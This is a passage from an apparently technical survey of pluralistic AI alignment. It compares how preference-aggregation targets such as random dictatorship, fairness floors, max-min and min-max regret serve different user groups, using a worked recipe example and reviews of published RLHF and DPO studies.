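A random dictatorship, like the random-annotator procedure, has the unusual property of giving nobody a reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the Stanford chapter also covers, shows that a rule without randomness that can pick any of at least three options either gives someone a reason to lie in some populations or always picks the same person's favorite.

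Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the result to a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, when people's utilities are linear in known features. Each person does best by reporting honestly, as long as the designer fixes everyone's chance of selection in advance. The designer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person, because a single model that randomises its answers can give every person the same expected welfare as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close.

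They also prove that this honesty can sacrifice almost all of the attainable welfare. For any fraction, however small, some population gets at most that fraction of the best possible average gain over a coin toss. This happens when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way.

The stew and the optional-meat dish are such a case. A coin toss between them gives an average utility of 1.15. Always serving the optional-meat dish gives 1.4, which is 0.25 more than the coin toss. A random dictatorship serves the stew 70% of the time and gives 1.05, which is less than the coin toss.

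The losses were smaller in real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the language-model responses in Community Alignment. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best average welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered, not about which option was better. In the trolley problems and Community Alignment, they did disagree about which option was better, but no small group with very strong preferences faced a large, nearly indifferent majority. Some Community Alignment annotators were still worse off than under a coin toss, whether the policy was the random dictatorship, standard RLHF or the one with the highest average utility.

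## Fairness floors, equal outcomes and the worst-off group

Always serving the stew (A) is Pareto-efficient, but it gives vegetarians a utility of −4. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to specify how badly any group may fare, and fairness-constrained targets express that limit as a formula.

"Fairness" has other meanings in this field. It can refer to how a model describes different people, for example whether every nurse in its stories is a woman. In work on reward models, it can mean scoring different kinds of data evenly, so that a long answer does not outscore an equally good short one. Neither kind of fairness determines how well the model serves different people. An assistant could write respectfully about vegetarians and learn from a reward model with no length bias, but still recommend meat dishes to vegetarian users.

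### Four rules

As before, $u_g(\pi)$ is a group's expected utility and $\bar u(\pi)$ the population average. A fairness floor sets a minimum $b_g$ for each group, and the developer takes the policy with the highest average among those that respect it:

$$\max_\pi\;\bar u(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_g(\pi)\ge b_g\ \text{ for every } g.$$

A gap limit restricts how far apart two groups may be, wherever they stand:

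$$\max_\pi\;\bar u(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |u_g(\pi)-u_h(\pi)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } g,h.$$

Max-min drops the average and makes the lowest group utility as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;u_g(\pi).$$

Min-max regret looks at what each group loses compared with the policy that suits it best, and makes the largest loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}u_g(\pi')-u_g(\pi)\Big].$$

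In the recipe example, helping the vegetarians efficiently means replacing some of the optional-meat dish (B) with the rich vegetarian dish (D). If D's share is $t$, meat-eaters get $2-2t$, vegetarians get $3t$ and the average is $1.4-0.5t$.

| Rule | B | D | Meat-eaters | Vegetarians | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average utility alone | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Gap of at most 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
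| Floor of 1 for vegetarians | 67% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Max-min | 60% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Min-max regret | 60% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Max-min and min-max regret agree here because each group's favourite dish happens to be worth 3 to it, so the group with the lowest utility also has the largest regret.

### Equality can make everyone worse off

Exact equality means setting the gap limit to zero. The 60–40 mixture of B and D meets this limit. So does the salad (C), which gives both groups 1, and so does serving the stew 30% of the time and the rich vegetarian dish 70% of the time, which gives both groups 0.9. A developer who checks only whether outcomes are equal can't distinguish these policies, although both groups do best under the 60–40 mixture. Philosophers use "levelling down" for changes that make people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better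 off.

Maximising the average under a gap limit excludes the salad in this example, but it doesn't prevent levelling down in general. Suppose the assistant had only two dishes: a lentil curry worth 3 to meat-eaters and 2 to vegetarians, and plain rice worth 1 to both. Exact equality would require it to serve rice every time. A gap limit of 0.5 would require rice half the time, giving average utilities of 2 for meat-eaters and 1.5 for vegetarians. Max-min and min-max regret both choose the curry, as does maximising the average under any floor the curry meets.

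Defenders of gap limits can reply that inequality is itself harmful, because people who learn that an assistant works better for others may stop trusting it. If so, the curry is worth less than 2 to vegetarians, and the developer should correct the utilities before applying any rule. Comparisons of single responses would not reveal this harm, since annotators don't see what other groups receive.

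Maximising the average subject to floors can't level down, because a change that helps someone and hurts nobody still meets every floor and raises the average. Max-min on its own can leave such improvements unused. Suppose 1% of users value every dish at 0. Then no policy can raise the lowest utility above 0, so max-min rates the optional-meat dish, the salad and the 60–40 mixture equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a developer can use the max-min value as everybody's floor and maximise the average subject to that floor. Here, that selects the optional-meat dish.

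### Why a floor acts as extra weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing floors has the same effect as giving more weight to the people the floors protect. They describe a model by its impact, a vector $\psi$. To calculate it, they multiply the feature difference between the two responses in each query by how far the model's choice probability is from one half, then average over queries. Person $n$'s welfare is $\theta_n^\top\psi$, where $\theta_n$ is that person's utility vector. Welfare is linear in $\psi$, so a floor on it is a linear constraint. According to their Theorem 4 and Corollary 2, the best model under the floors also maximises a weighted sum of welfare in which person $n$'s weight rises from $w_n$ to $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is never negative, and it is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor.

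In the recipe example, let $V(b)$ be the highest average utility of any policy that gives vegetarians a utility of at least $b$. Raising $b$ only removes policies, so $V$ never increases. The function $V$ is also concave, because a coin toss between the best policy for floor $b$ and the best policy for floor $c$ gives vegetarians at least $(b+c)/2$ and has an average utility of $(V(b)+V(c))/2$. So $V((b+c)/2)$ is at least that high.

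A concave curve lies on or below its tangents. Let $-\eta$ be the slope of a tangent at $b$, and write $u_v$ for the vegetarians' utility. Every policy then satisfies

$$\bar u(\pi)\;\le\;V\big(u_v(\pi)\big)\;\le\;V(b)-\eta\,\big(u_v(\pi)-b\big),$$

which rearranges to

$$\bar u(\pi)+\eta\,u_v(\pi)\;\le\;V(b)+\eta\,b.$$

The best policy under the floor has an average of exactly $V(b)$ and gives vegetarians at least $b$, so for that policy the left side is at least as large as the right. The two sides must therefore be equal, which means the policy maximises $\bar u+\eta u_v$. Equality also requires either $\eta=0$ or a vegetarian utility of exactly $b$, so the floor adds weight to vegetarians' utility only when it binds.

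In the example, a floor of 0 or below does not lower the average, because the optional-meat dish already meets it, and no policy can meet a floor above 3. Between 0 and 3, each unit of floor moves another third of the servings from B to D and lowers the average by one-sixth. So $\eta=1/6$ for a floor of 1, which raises the vegetarians' weight from 0.30 to about 0.47 and leaves the meat-eaters' at 0.70. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.40 for vegetarians and 0.60 for meat-eaters.

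At those weights, B, D and all their mixtures tie, as in the previous section, so a developer can't tell from the weights alone to serve D a third of the time. The penalty for leaving the reference model breaks the tie. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same uniform reference model, a vegetarian weight of 0.44 produces a policy with 63% B, 32% D and 5% salad, and vegetarians get exactly 1. A developer can find the right weight by raising it when the group is below its floor and lowering it when the group is above.

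The extra weight depends on both the options and the size of the group. If vegetarians made up 1% of users, a floor of 1 would still require one-third D. Their share of the total weight would have to rise from 1% to the same 40%, and raising the floor by one unit would lower average utility by 0.65 instead of one-sixth.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several ways to set a floor. One guarantees that nobody does worse than under a random choice. If that choice is among the four dishes, always serving B meets both groups' floors. Another guarantees everyone at least what they would get under a random dictatorship. The best policy is then the mixture of 90% B and 10% stew from the previous section. The binding floor in this case protects the majority, so floors don't automatically favour a minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider constraints that let a person lose more when everybody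 else gains more.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the best-known max-min method for language models in 2024. They sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group. In every round of training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and update the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

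In the recipe example, the updates would alternate between the groups as each became the worse off. If the process settled, about 60% of the updates would favour the meat-eaters and 40% the vegetarians. Their combined effect would be equivalent to a score of 1.2 for B and for D, 1.0 for the salad and 0.2 for the stew. The compromise dish would therefore gain even though it is neither group's favourite.

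The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small, old models and simulated annotators. In the film-review experiment, which used GPT-2 and a 20% minority, max-min training produced short, positive text that suited both groups. The experiment shows that the method can find such a response when one exists, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when none does.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing annotators who had contrasting preferences. A single reward model trained on ten majority users for each minority user predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0% of the time. With equal numbers the figures were 66.8% and 70.4%. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on three pairs of groups and counted how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original model:

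| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First pair | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Each cell gives the two groups' win rates in per cent, with the majority first where the data are uneven. The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher with the max-min models than with the 10:1 model. However, the max-min models appear to have learned from evenly split groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gains 2 to 8 points and the first gains 1 to 2. With only 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

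### A later test with scarce minorities

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues compared this method's separate reward models with their own shared representation, keeping the max-min objective for both. One task was a variant of the film-review experiment, in which the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted mostly positive but also short text. The other task, which is closer to a real conflict, used school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority about detailed, step-by-step questioning.

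The table gives the minority's average score. Training with the true rewards reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Minority's share | Films, separate models | Films, shared | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
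| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, the separate models again served smaller minorities worse, although the max-min objective protects a small group as much as a large one. In mathematics, separate models overtook shared ones once the minority reached 15%, which suggests that sharing helps when a group has little data and hurts when it has enough of its own. The separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data should not hurt, so results probably vary between training runs by more than these differences.

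Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the extra data max-min needs to identify the worst-off group. The bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16. They measure the gap as the difference in entropy, or spread, between the groups' ideal policies, relying on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward has the highest entropy. The lemma can't hold for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy or its entropy.

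### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO. They minimise the largest training loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal D_g),$$

where $\mathcal D_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. Training alternates between two steps. One raises the weight of groups that have built up high losses, and the other improves the policy on the weighted loss. For policies in which only the last layer changes, they prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation now more familiar as the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.

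Unlike max-min utility, this method includes the group's label in the prompt, so the policy can give each group its own answer. An assistant trained this way could offer the stew to meat-eaters and D to vegetarians without compromise. The method therefore protects groups whose preferences are hard to learn, rather than settling a conflict over one response.

The other difference is that loss measures prediction error, which stays high when people choose unpredictably. Suppose the policy already predicts both groups' choices between the stew and the optional-meat dish as well as possible. Meat-eaters pick the stew 73% of the time, so their loss can't fall below 0.58. Vegetarians are almost certain to pick the other dish, so their minimum is 0.09. The method would keep raising the meat-eaters' weight, even though the policy has nothing left to learn about them from this pair.

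Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two synthetic groups, with a total of 300 comparisons. It had a lower worst-group error than standard training, most clearly when the groups differed in both size and preferences. When they differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size gave much of the same improvement.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss in place of DPO's. Each country's most popular answer was treated as preferred and a random other answer as rejected, so the training data contained no disagreement within a country. Over five runs, the method improved the worst-served country's loss and accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries. It did this by giving more weight to the two countries on which the model initially did worst.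 Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that worst-case training may be too conservative.

### Min-max regret with hidden types

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to merge their types' policies $\pi_k^*$ into one for users of unknown type. DPO's formula lets them compute regret from the policies alone, because it expresses a type's reward through $\pi_k^*$:

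$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_k^*}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The unknown constant in the reward appears in both terms and cancels. $R_k$ can be negative because $\pi_k^*$ maximises reward minus the penalty, so another policy may earn more reward by moving further from the reference model. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero.

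Solving this exactly would require generating text continually and keeping every type's policy in memory. A lighter version starts with equal weights for the types. It runs a few batches of DPO, weighting each annotator's labels by the weights of the types the annotator probably belongs to. It then measures each type's regret, gives types with more regret exponentially more weight, and repeats.

| Worst regret of any type | Min-max regret | Plain DPO | Equal mix of the types' policies |
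|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opinion polls, four countries | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Synthetic personalities | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |

On the polls, the method cut the worst regret by 46% compared with plain DPO. On the personality data, the paper's description of "almost halving the regret values" is accurate only for the comparison with the equal mix. Compared with plain DPO, the method cut the worst regret by 17%, and another type's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. The final score also didn't use the simulated annotators' judgments, because the regrets were calculated for types and policies that the method itself inferred.

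The lighter version reweights labels, which is not the same as reweighting utilities. If engineers gave vegetarians 40% of the weight in a pooled fit of the four dishes, B would have the highest Borda score and everyone would get B. B and D tie only when the vegetarians' weight reaches about 49%. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights until the regrets balance can in principle find that weight, but a developer who applied the floor theorem's weights to pooled labels would miss it.

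### Rules that depend on an arbitrary zero

Adding 1 to all the meat-eaters' utilities changes none of their choices, but it makes them look better off. The max-min solution then shifts from 40% D to 60% D, which in the original units gives meat-eaters 0.8 and vegetarians 1.8. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners therefore either normalise the rewards or use only the comparisons and rankings they imply. MaxMin-RLHF, as published, compares the groups' fitted scores directly, so the group it treats as worst off may depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model.

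The next table shows D's share of the servings under each rule after different changes of scale. B makes up the rest.

| Rule | Original | Meat-eaters +1 | Vegetarians +1 | Vegetarians doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap of at most 1 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Floor of 1 for vegetarians | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Max-min | 40% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Min-max regret | 40% | 40% | 40% | 62.5% |

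Only min-max regret is unaffected by both additions, because it measures each group from its own best outcome. For the same reason, Shirali and colleagues' argument for excluding max-min does not apply to it, since that argument covers only rules that score a response from its own utilities alone.

Comparing regret across groups still requires a common unit of utility. Doubling the vegetarians' utilities makes them look better off, so max-min gives them less D. It also makes their losses look larger, so min-max regret gives them more. The floor rule gives 100% D because the doubling gives D the highest average and the floor no longer binds.

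Regret also depends on options that nobody receives. Suppose the assistant could suggest a fifth dish, worth 5 to vegetarians and −20 to meat-eaters. The vegetarians' best outcome would rise from 3 to 5, and min-max regret would move to 80% D, even though the new dish would never be served. Max-min would stay at 40% D. A group can therefore gain under min-max regret from options that it values highly but that are far too bad for everyone else. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect if the reference model rarely produces such responses.

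Measuring gains over a baseline would give max-min or a floor the zero point it lacks, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a random dish, max-min serves D only 10% of the time instead of 40%, because meat-eaters already do well with a random dish.

### Small groups and noisy estimates

Max-min also tends to select groups whose utility has been underestimated. Suppose 20 groups all have a true utility of 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.44 on average, so max-min will prioritize a group that only looks badly off. Small groups have larger standard errors, so they are the most likely to be picked by mistake and also the most likely to look well off when they aren't.

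Besides borrowing strength from other groups, a developer who uses a floor can add a safety margin. If the vegetarians' estimated utility is exactly 1 with a standard error of 0.3, the policy has about a 50% chance of missing a floor of 1. Aiming for an estimate of 1.5 reduces that chance to about 5%. The margin raises D's share from one-third to one-half and lowers average utility by another 0.08, a small loss compared with the effort of collecting much more data. If vegetarians were 1% of users, the same margin would lower average utility by about 0.33.

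### Choosing the groups

A developer can meet a floor by choosing convenient groups. In the earlier example with age groups, always serving B gives users under 30 an average of 1.00 and older users an average of 1.67, which meets a floor of 1 for both groups even though every vegetarian gets 0. The min-max regret policy also depends on the grouping. With the age groups, it serves D 20% of the time instead of 40%.

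Finer groups or inferred types could reveal the vegetarians, but they have the drawbacks already described for subgroup targets. A developer can sensibly name the groups before training, then test the finished policy on other divisions of the same people. Adding a group cannot raise the max-min value, so a low value may just mean that the developer checked more groups.

### What everyone else gives up

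Moving from the highest average to max-min takes 0.8 from each meat-eater and gives 1.2 to each vegetarian. Many people would accept that trade, but max-min also requires much worse ones, because it doesn't account for how many people lose or how much.

Suppose 1% of users dislike everything, valuing D at −1.9 and the other dishes at −2. They are the worst off under every policy, so max-min always serves D, which raises their utility by 0.1 and lowers each meat-eater's from 1.2 to 0. This barely helps the worst off, even if they have the strongest claim on help, as proponents of max-min can argue.

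Min-max regret handles this case well. The unhappy 1% can lose at most 0.1, so they don't affect the result and the 60–40 mixture remains. A floor also works if the developer sets it at a level the options can reach, such as −2 for this group, although a lower floor for people who are hard to please may look like giving up on them. Wojtowicz and colleagues trace the loss caused by floors in Community Alignment to a small number of people whose floors bind, which suggests that a few people can determine the size of that loss in real data too.

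Some developers may prefer to trade the worst case against the average, as Ramesh and colleagues do for training losses. Applied to utilities, this means maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar u(\pi)+\lambda\,\min_g u_g(\pi)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the original recipe example, the policy always serves B when $\lambda$ is below one-seventh and jumps to the max-min mixture when it is above. A floor gives finer control. Any minimum between 0 and 1.2 for the vegetarians produces its own mixture, and the developer can state its price to the meat-eaters in advance, at two-thirds of a unit for each unit the vegetarians gain.

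## Who is served under each target on the same data

Each target leads to a different policy for suggesting dinner recipes to the same users, 70% of them meat-eaters and 30% vegetarians. The table below orders the policies by how well they serve meat-eaters, except that separate policies come last because they work only if the assistant knows who is asking. The proportional lottery is the random dictatorship. The fallback in Nash bargaining is that the assistant gives no recipe, which is worth 0 to both groups.

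| Target | Policy | Meat-eaters | Vegetarians | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled fit | A | 3.00 | −4.00 | 0.90 |
| Proportional lottery | 70% A, 30% D | 2.10 | −1.90 | 0.90 |
| Average utility | B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Nash bargaining | 70% B, 30% D | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Floor of 1 for vegetarians | 67% B, 33% D | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Max-min | 60% B, 40% D | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
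| Separate policies | A for meat-eaters, D for vegetarians | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The two groups rank the six single policies in opposite orders. If users voted on which target to use, the pooled fit would beat each of the other five by 70% to 30%, so choosing the target by vote would itself favour the meat-eaters.

The amount each meat-eater loses per unit gained by each vegetarian changes sharply down the table. Replacing the pooled fit with the lottery takes 0.9 from each meat-eater and gives each vegetarian 2.1, which leaves the average unchanged because there are more meat-eaters. Moving from the lottery to the highest average takes only 0.1 from each meat-eater and gives each vegetarian 1.9. After that, each meat-eater loses two-thirds of a unit for every further unit each vegetarian gains. Most of what vegetarians can gain from a single policy therefore comes from no longer serving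 the stew, and the choice among average utility, Nash bargaining, a floor and max-min matters less to them.

### Measuring welfare person by person

In practice, a developer has to estimate people's utilities from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in four domains, then calculated how well several targets would serve each person.

- **Kidney allocation:** Respondents each answered about 400 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed on five features, including years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained.
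- **Food distribution:** Nineteen people with a stake in a food-rescue programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients, described by seven features such as distance and poverty.
- **Trolley problems:** Participants in Moral Machine, a very large online experiment, chose between two groups of characters drawn from 20 types, such as doctors, children and dogs.
- **Language-model responses:** The data cover 2,387 Community Alignment annotators who had each made at least 20 choices.

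The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with utility as a weighted sum of the features. For the language-model responses, they used a text encoder to turn each response into numbers, then reduced these to 15 interpretable dimensions. A penalty on large weights pulls the estimates for people with few choices closer to zero, so those people have somewhat less influence on the average.

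Welfare is again a person's gain over a coin toss, averaged over queries:

$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Delta_n(z)\,\big(q(z)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta_n(z)$ is how much more person $n$ values the first option in query $z$, and $q(z)$ is the model's chance of choosing that option. Someone who values their preferred option by 2 more than the other gains 0.8 if the model picks it 90% of the time and loses 0.8 if the model picks it 10% of the time. The researchers divided each result by the highest average welfare any model could achieve.

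The comparison covers the policy with the highest average, the pooled fit, a random dictatorship that gives everyone an equal chance, and the highest average under floors of different heights. The results are calculated from the fitted utilities, not measured on a trained language model. They assume that the model will face the same queries as the people in the data.

### What the random dictatorship costs

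The random dictatorship's average gain over a coin toss was between a sixth and two-fifths smaller than the best average gain. The majority margin in the table below is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, averaged over queries. The last column shows how often a person's fitted utilities predicted choices held out of the fit.

| Domain | Loss of average welfare | Average majority margin | Accuracy of individual fits |
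|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The lottery's loss depends on the margin. If 80% of people prefer the option with the higher average utility, the lottery picks it 80% of the time and captures 60% of the gain from always picking it. If margins were unrelated to how much was at stake, the losses would be at least 34%, 40%, 48% and 59%. All four actual losses are lower, so people must have agreed more on the queries where more was at stake on average.

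The recipe example has the opposite pattern. On the same measure, the lottery's loss is 140% in the choice between the stew and the optional-meat dish.

The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The fits predicted only 60% of held-out choices, and their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance. Errors in individual estimates make people look more divided than they are, so part of the 41.8% may be noise. The food figure comes from 19 people who were not a random sample of any larger population.

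Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on utility being linear in each feature by adding squared terms. These clearly improved predictions only for kidneys. If people's utilities were quadratic, a developer who assumed they were linear would lose 1.1% of the best average welfare for kidneys and 4.0% for language-model responses. The shape of the utility function therefore matters much less here than the choice between the average and the lottery.

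### Disagreement about direction and about intensity

Suppose that half of the people prefer the first option by 5 and the other half prefer it by 1. The average, a majority vote, a random dictatorship and any fairness floor all lead to the first option. Now suppose that the second half prefer the second option by 1 instead. The policy with the highest average picks the first option every time and gains an average of 1 over a coin toss. A random dictatorship picks each option half the time and gains nothing. A floor that protects everyone from doing worse than a coin toss also rules out any gain.

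When people disagree about which of two options is better, any choice other than a coin toss leaves someone worse off than a coin toss would, and the target determines who.

The loss is larger for food than for language-model responses, even though the kidney and food data should show the smallest losses because people in those data differed mainly in intensity.

The likely explanation is that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured direction one feature at a time, while the model chooses between whole options. Suppose two people agree on the direction of two features: both want donated food to go to poorer recipients and to nearby ones. One gives poverty a weight of 3 and nearness a weight of 1, and the other gives them 1 and 3. If one recipient is a unit poorer and the other a unit nearer, the first person prefers the poorer recipient by 2 and the second prefers the nearer one by 2. They disagree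 on the direction of the overall choice because they differ in intensity across features. A developer who wants to know whether the choice of target matters should therefore measure agreement on realistic queries, as the majority margin does.

### Who does worse than under a coin toss

Welfare varied widely among the Community Alignment annotators under the highest average, the pooled fit and the random dictatorship. The published charts show a tail of annotators below zero, meaning they do worse than under a coin toss, but Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report what share of annotators this is.

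The spread grew under all three policies when the researchers assumed that people choose more predictably. Making the model more decisive has a similar effect, because it helps people whose preferences tend to match the model's choices and hurts people whose preferences tend to oppose them. A developer can therefore widen the gap between users without changing the reward, by training with a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model.

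When choices were predictable, welfare varied least under the random dictatorship in all four datasets. The pooled fit ranked second, but welfare varied much more under it. In theory, the two policies coincide when people choose without noise and everyone labels the same mix of queries, so the gap may have arisen because different people answered different queries.

A model that always tosses a coin has no spread, so a small spread is not a benefit in itself. The random dictatorship is partway to such a model because it randomizes on every contested query.

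Welfare floors removed the tail of people who were harmed. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried three floors on the Community Alignment data. As the floor rose towards the coin-toss level, more people ended up exactly at the floor and average welfare fell. They chart this loss, again without giving percentages.

An extreme case shows why it can be large. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, any model that helps one harms the other, so only a coin toss leaves both at 0 or above. The same is true of a larger population if every model that differs on average from a coin toss would leave somebody worse off. The more people have their own floor, the more likely it is that one of them would lose, so guaranteeing a floor for each of 2,387 annotators is much harder than guaranteeing one for vegetarians as a group.

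If the developer removed one of the few annotators responsible for most of this loss, that person would no longer have a floor and nearly everyone else would gain. The same pattern held under a different guarantee, which capped each person's loss at 5% of their largest possible gain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive a converse rule, which limits how much the model's accommodation of one person may harm everyone else. It gives people whose accommodation does a lot of harm less weight relative to others, though never less than they started with. The rule would be a poor basis for decisions about particular annotators. When the researchers estimated each person's effect on every other person from two random halves of the data, the estimates correlated at only 0.39 for Community Alignment, compared with 0.90 for the kidney data.

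### What happens when researchers train language models

With fitted utilities, researchers can compute exactly which policy is best for each target. Training a language model adds errors that can be larger than the differences between targets.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two opinion surveys, one grouped by country and the other by American demographic group. The models either estimated how often a group's members would give each answer or ranked the answers by popularity. Each group scored the result from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the group's own answers.

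The researchers compared three ways of combining the groups' scores into a reward: the plain average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low recent scores. If one group's recent score is 0.1 lower than another's, the adaptive rule gives the lower-scoring group 2.7 times the other's weight. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the rule returns to the plain average.

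On the international survey, the adaptive rule produced the highest average and worst-group scores for all three models. When the task was to estimate answer frequencies, the largest model scored 0.848 on average and 0.834 for the worst group. If training worked perfectly, no other reward could produce a higher average score than the plain average. The adaptive rule's lead on that score must therefore come from easier or more stable training, and doesn't show that the rule is a better target.

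When the target is the minimum, the training procedure takes the lowest group score on each question separately. This is a stricter aim than max-min over the groups' averages. Suppose two groups score 0.9 and 0.5 on one question and 0.5 and 0.9 on another. The minimum is 0.5 on both questions, although each group averages 0.7.

One result looks more like a real conflict between targets. When the largest model ranked answers to the American survey, training on the minimum gave a worst-group score of 0.294 and an average of 0.434, while the adaptive rule gave 0.285 and 0.499. Training on the minimum therefore scored 0.009 higher for the worst-served group but 0.065 lower on average.

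The comparison is only limited evidence about who is served. Many groups had not answered every question, so Srewa and colleagues used another model's predictions of the groups' answers both to train the policies and to score them. Matching a group's answers is also different from giving its members a response they value.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained on people's own ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. They then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, combining the toxicity ratings in five ways:

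| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---:|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The amount of data explains part of this ranking. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses, so the models trained on unanimous ratings had little training data. Averaging the ratings and taking one person's rating both give one label per response, so those two are easier to compare. Averaging reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much as taking one person's rating did.

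The researchers also trained separate models on different groups' ratings, and the models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. That is half the difference between averaging and majority voting, so in this experiment the rule for combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal.

These scores don't show whom the models served, because GPT-4o-mini, not the raters, judged the outputs. Models trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings. But the conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher on that quality. They may have wanted less change, in which case a model that changed less could suit them.

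### Changing the population instead of the summary

Another experiment kept the summary fixed and changed how much weight each rater received. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: weighting all raters equally, weighting them by their chance of selection for a representative panel, or using only the raters on one such panel. The panel version ranked first under all six methods of combining the evaluation results, and reweighting beat equal weighting. The differences grew with model size.

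The researchers prove that the panel objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the reweighted objective, so the panel's lead over reweighting must come from the particular panel drawn or from training. Both versions also outperform equal treatment, which is better evidence that the choice of population affects the finished model.

The wrong weights can also produce a better score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimated a population's survey answers without any training, by asking a language model for several perspectives within each demographic group and combining them. They weighted groups by population share, equally, or inversely to their share. Equal weights gave the best results overall, even though population shares would be exactly right if the estimates for each group were correct. The groups with more weight under population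 shares had larger errors, so giving them less weight improved the total. This supports using equal weights as an estimator with that model, but it doesn't justify making an equally weighted population the target.

### Simulated people and the missing test

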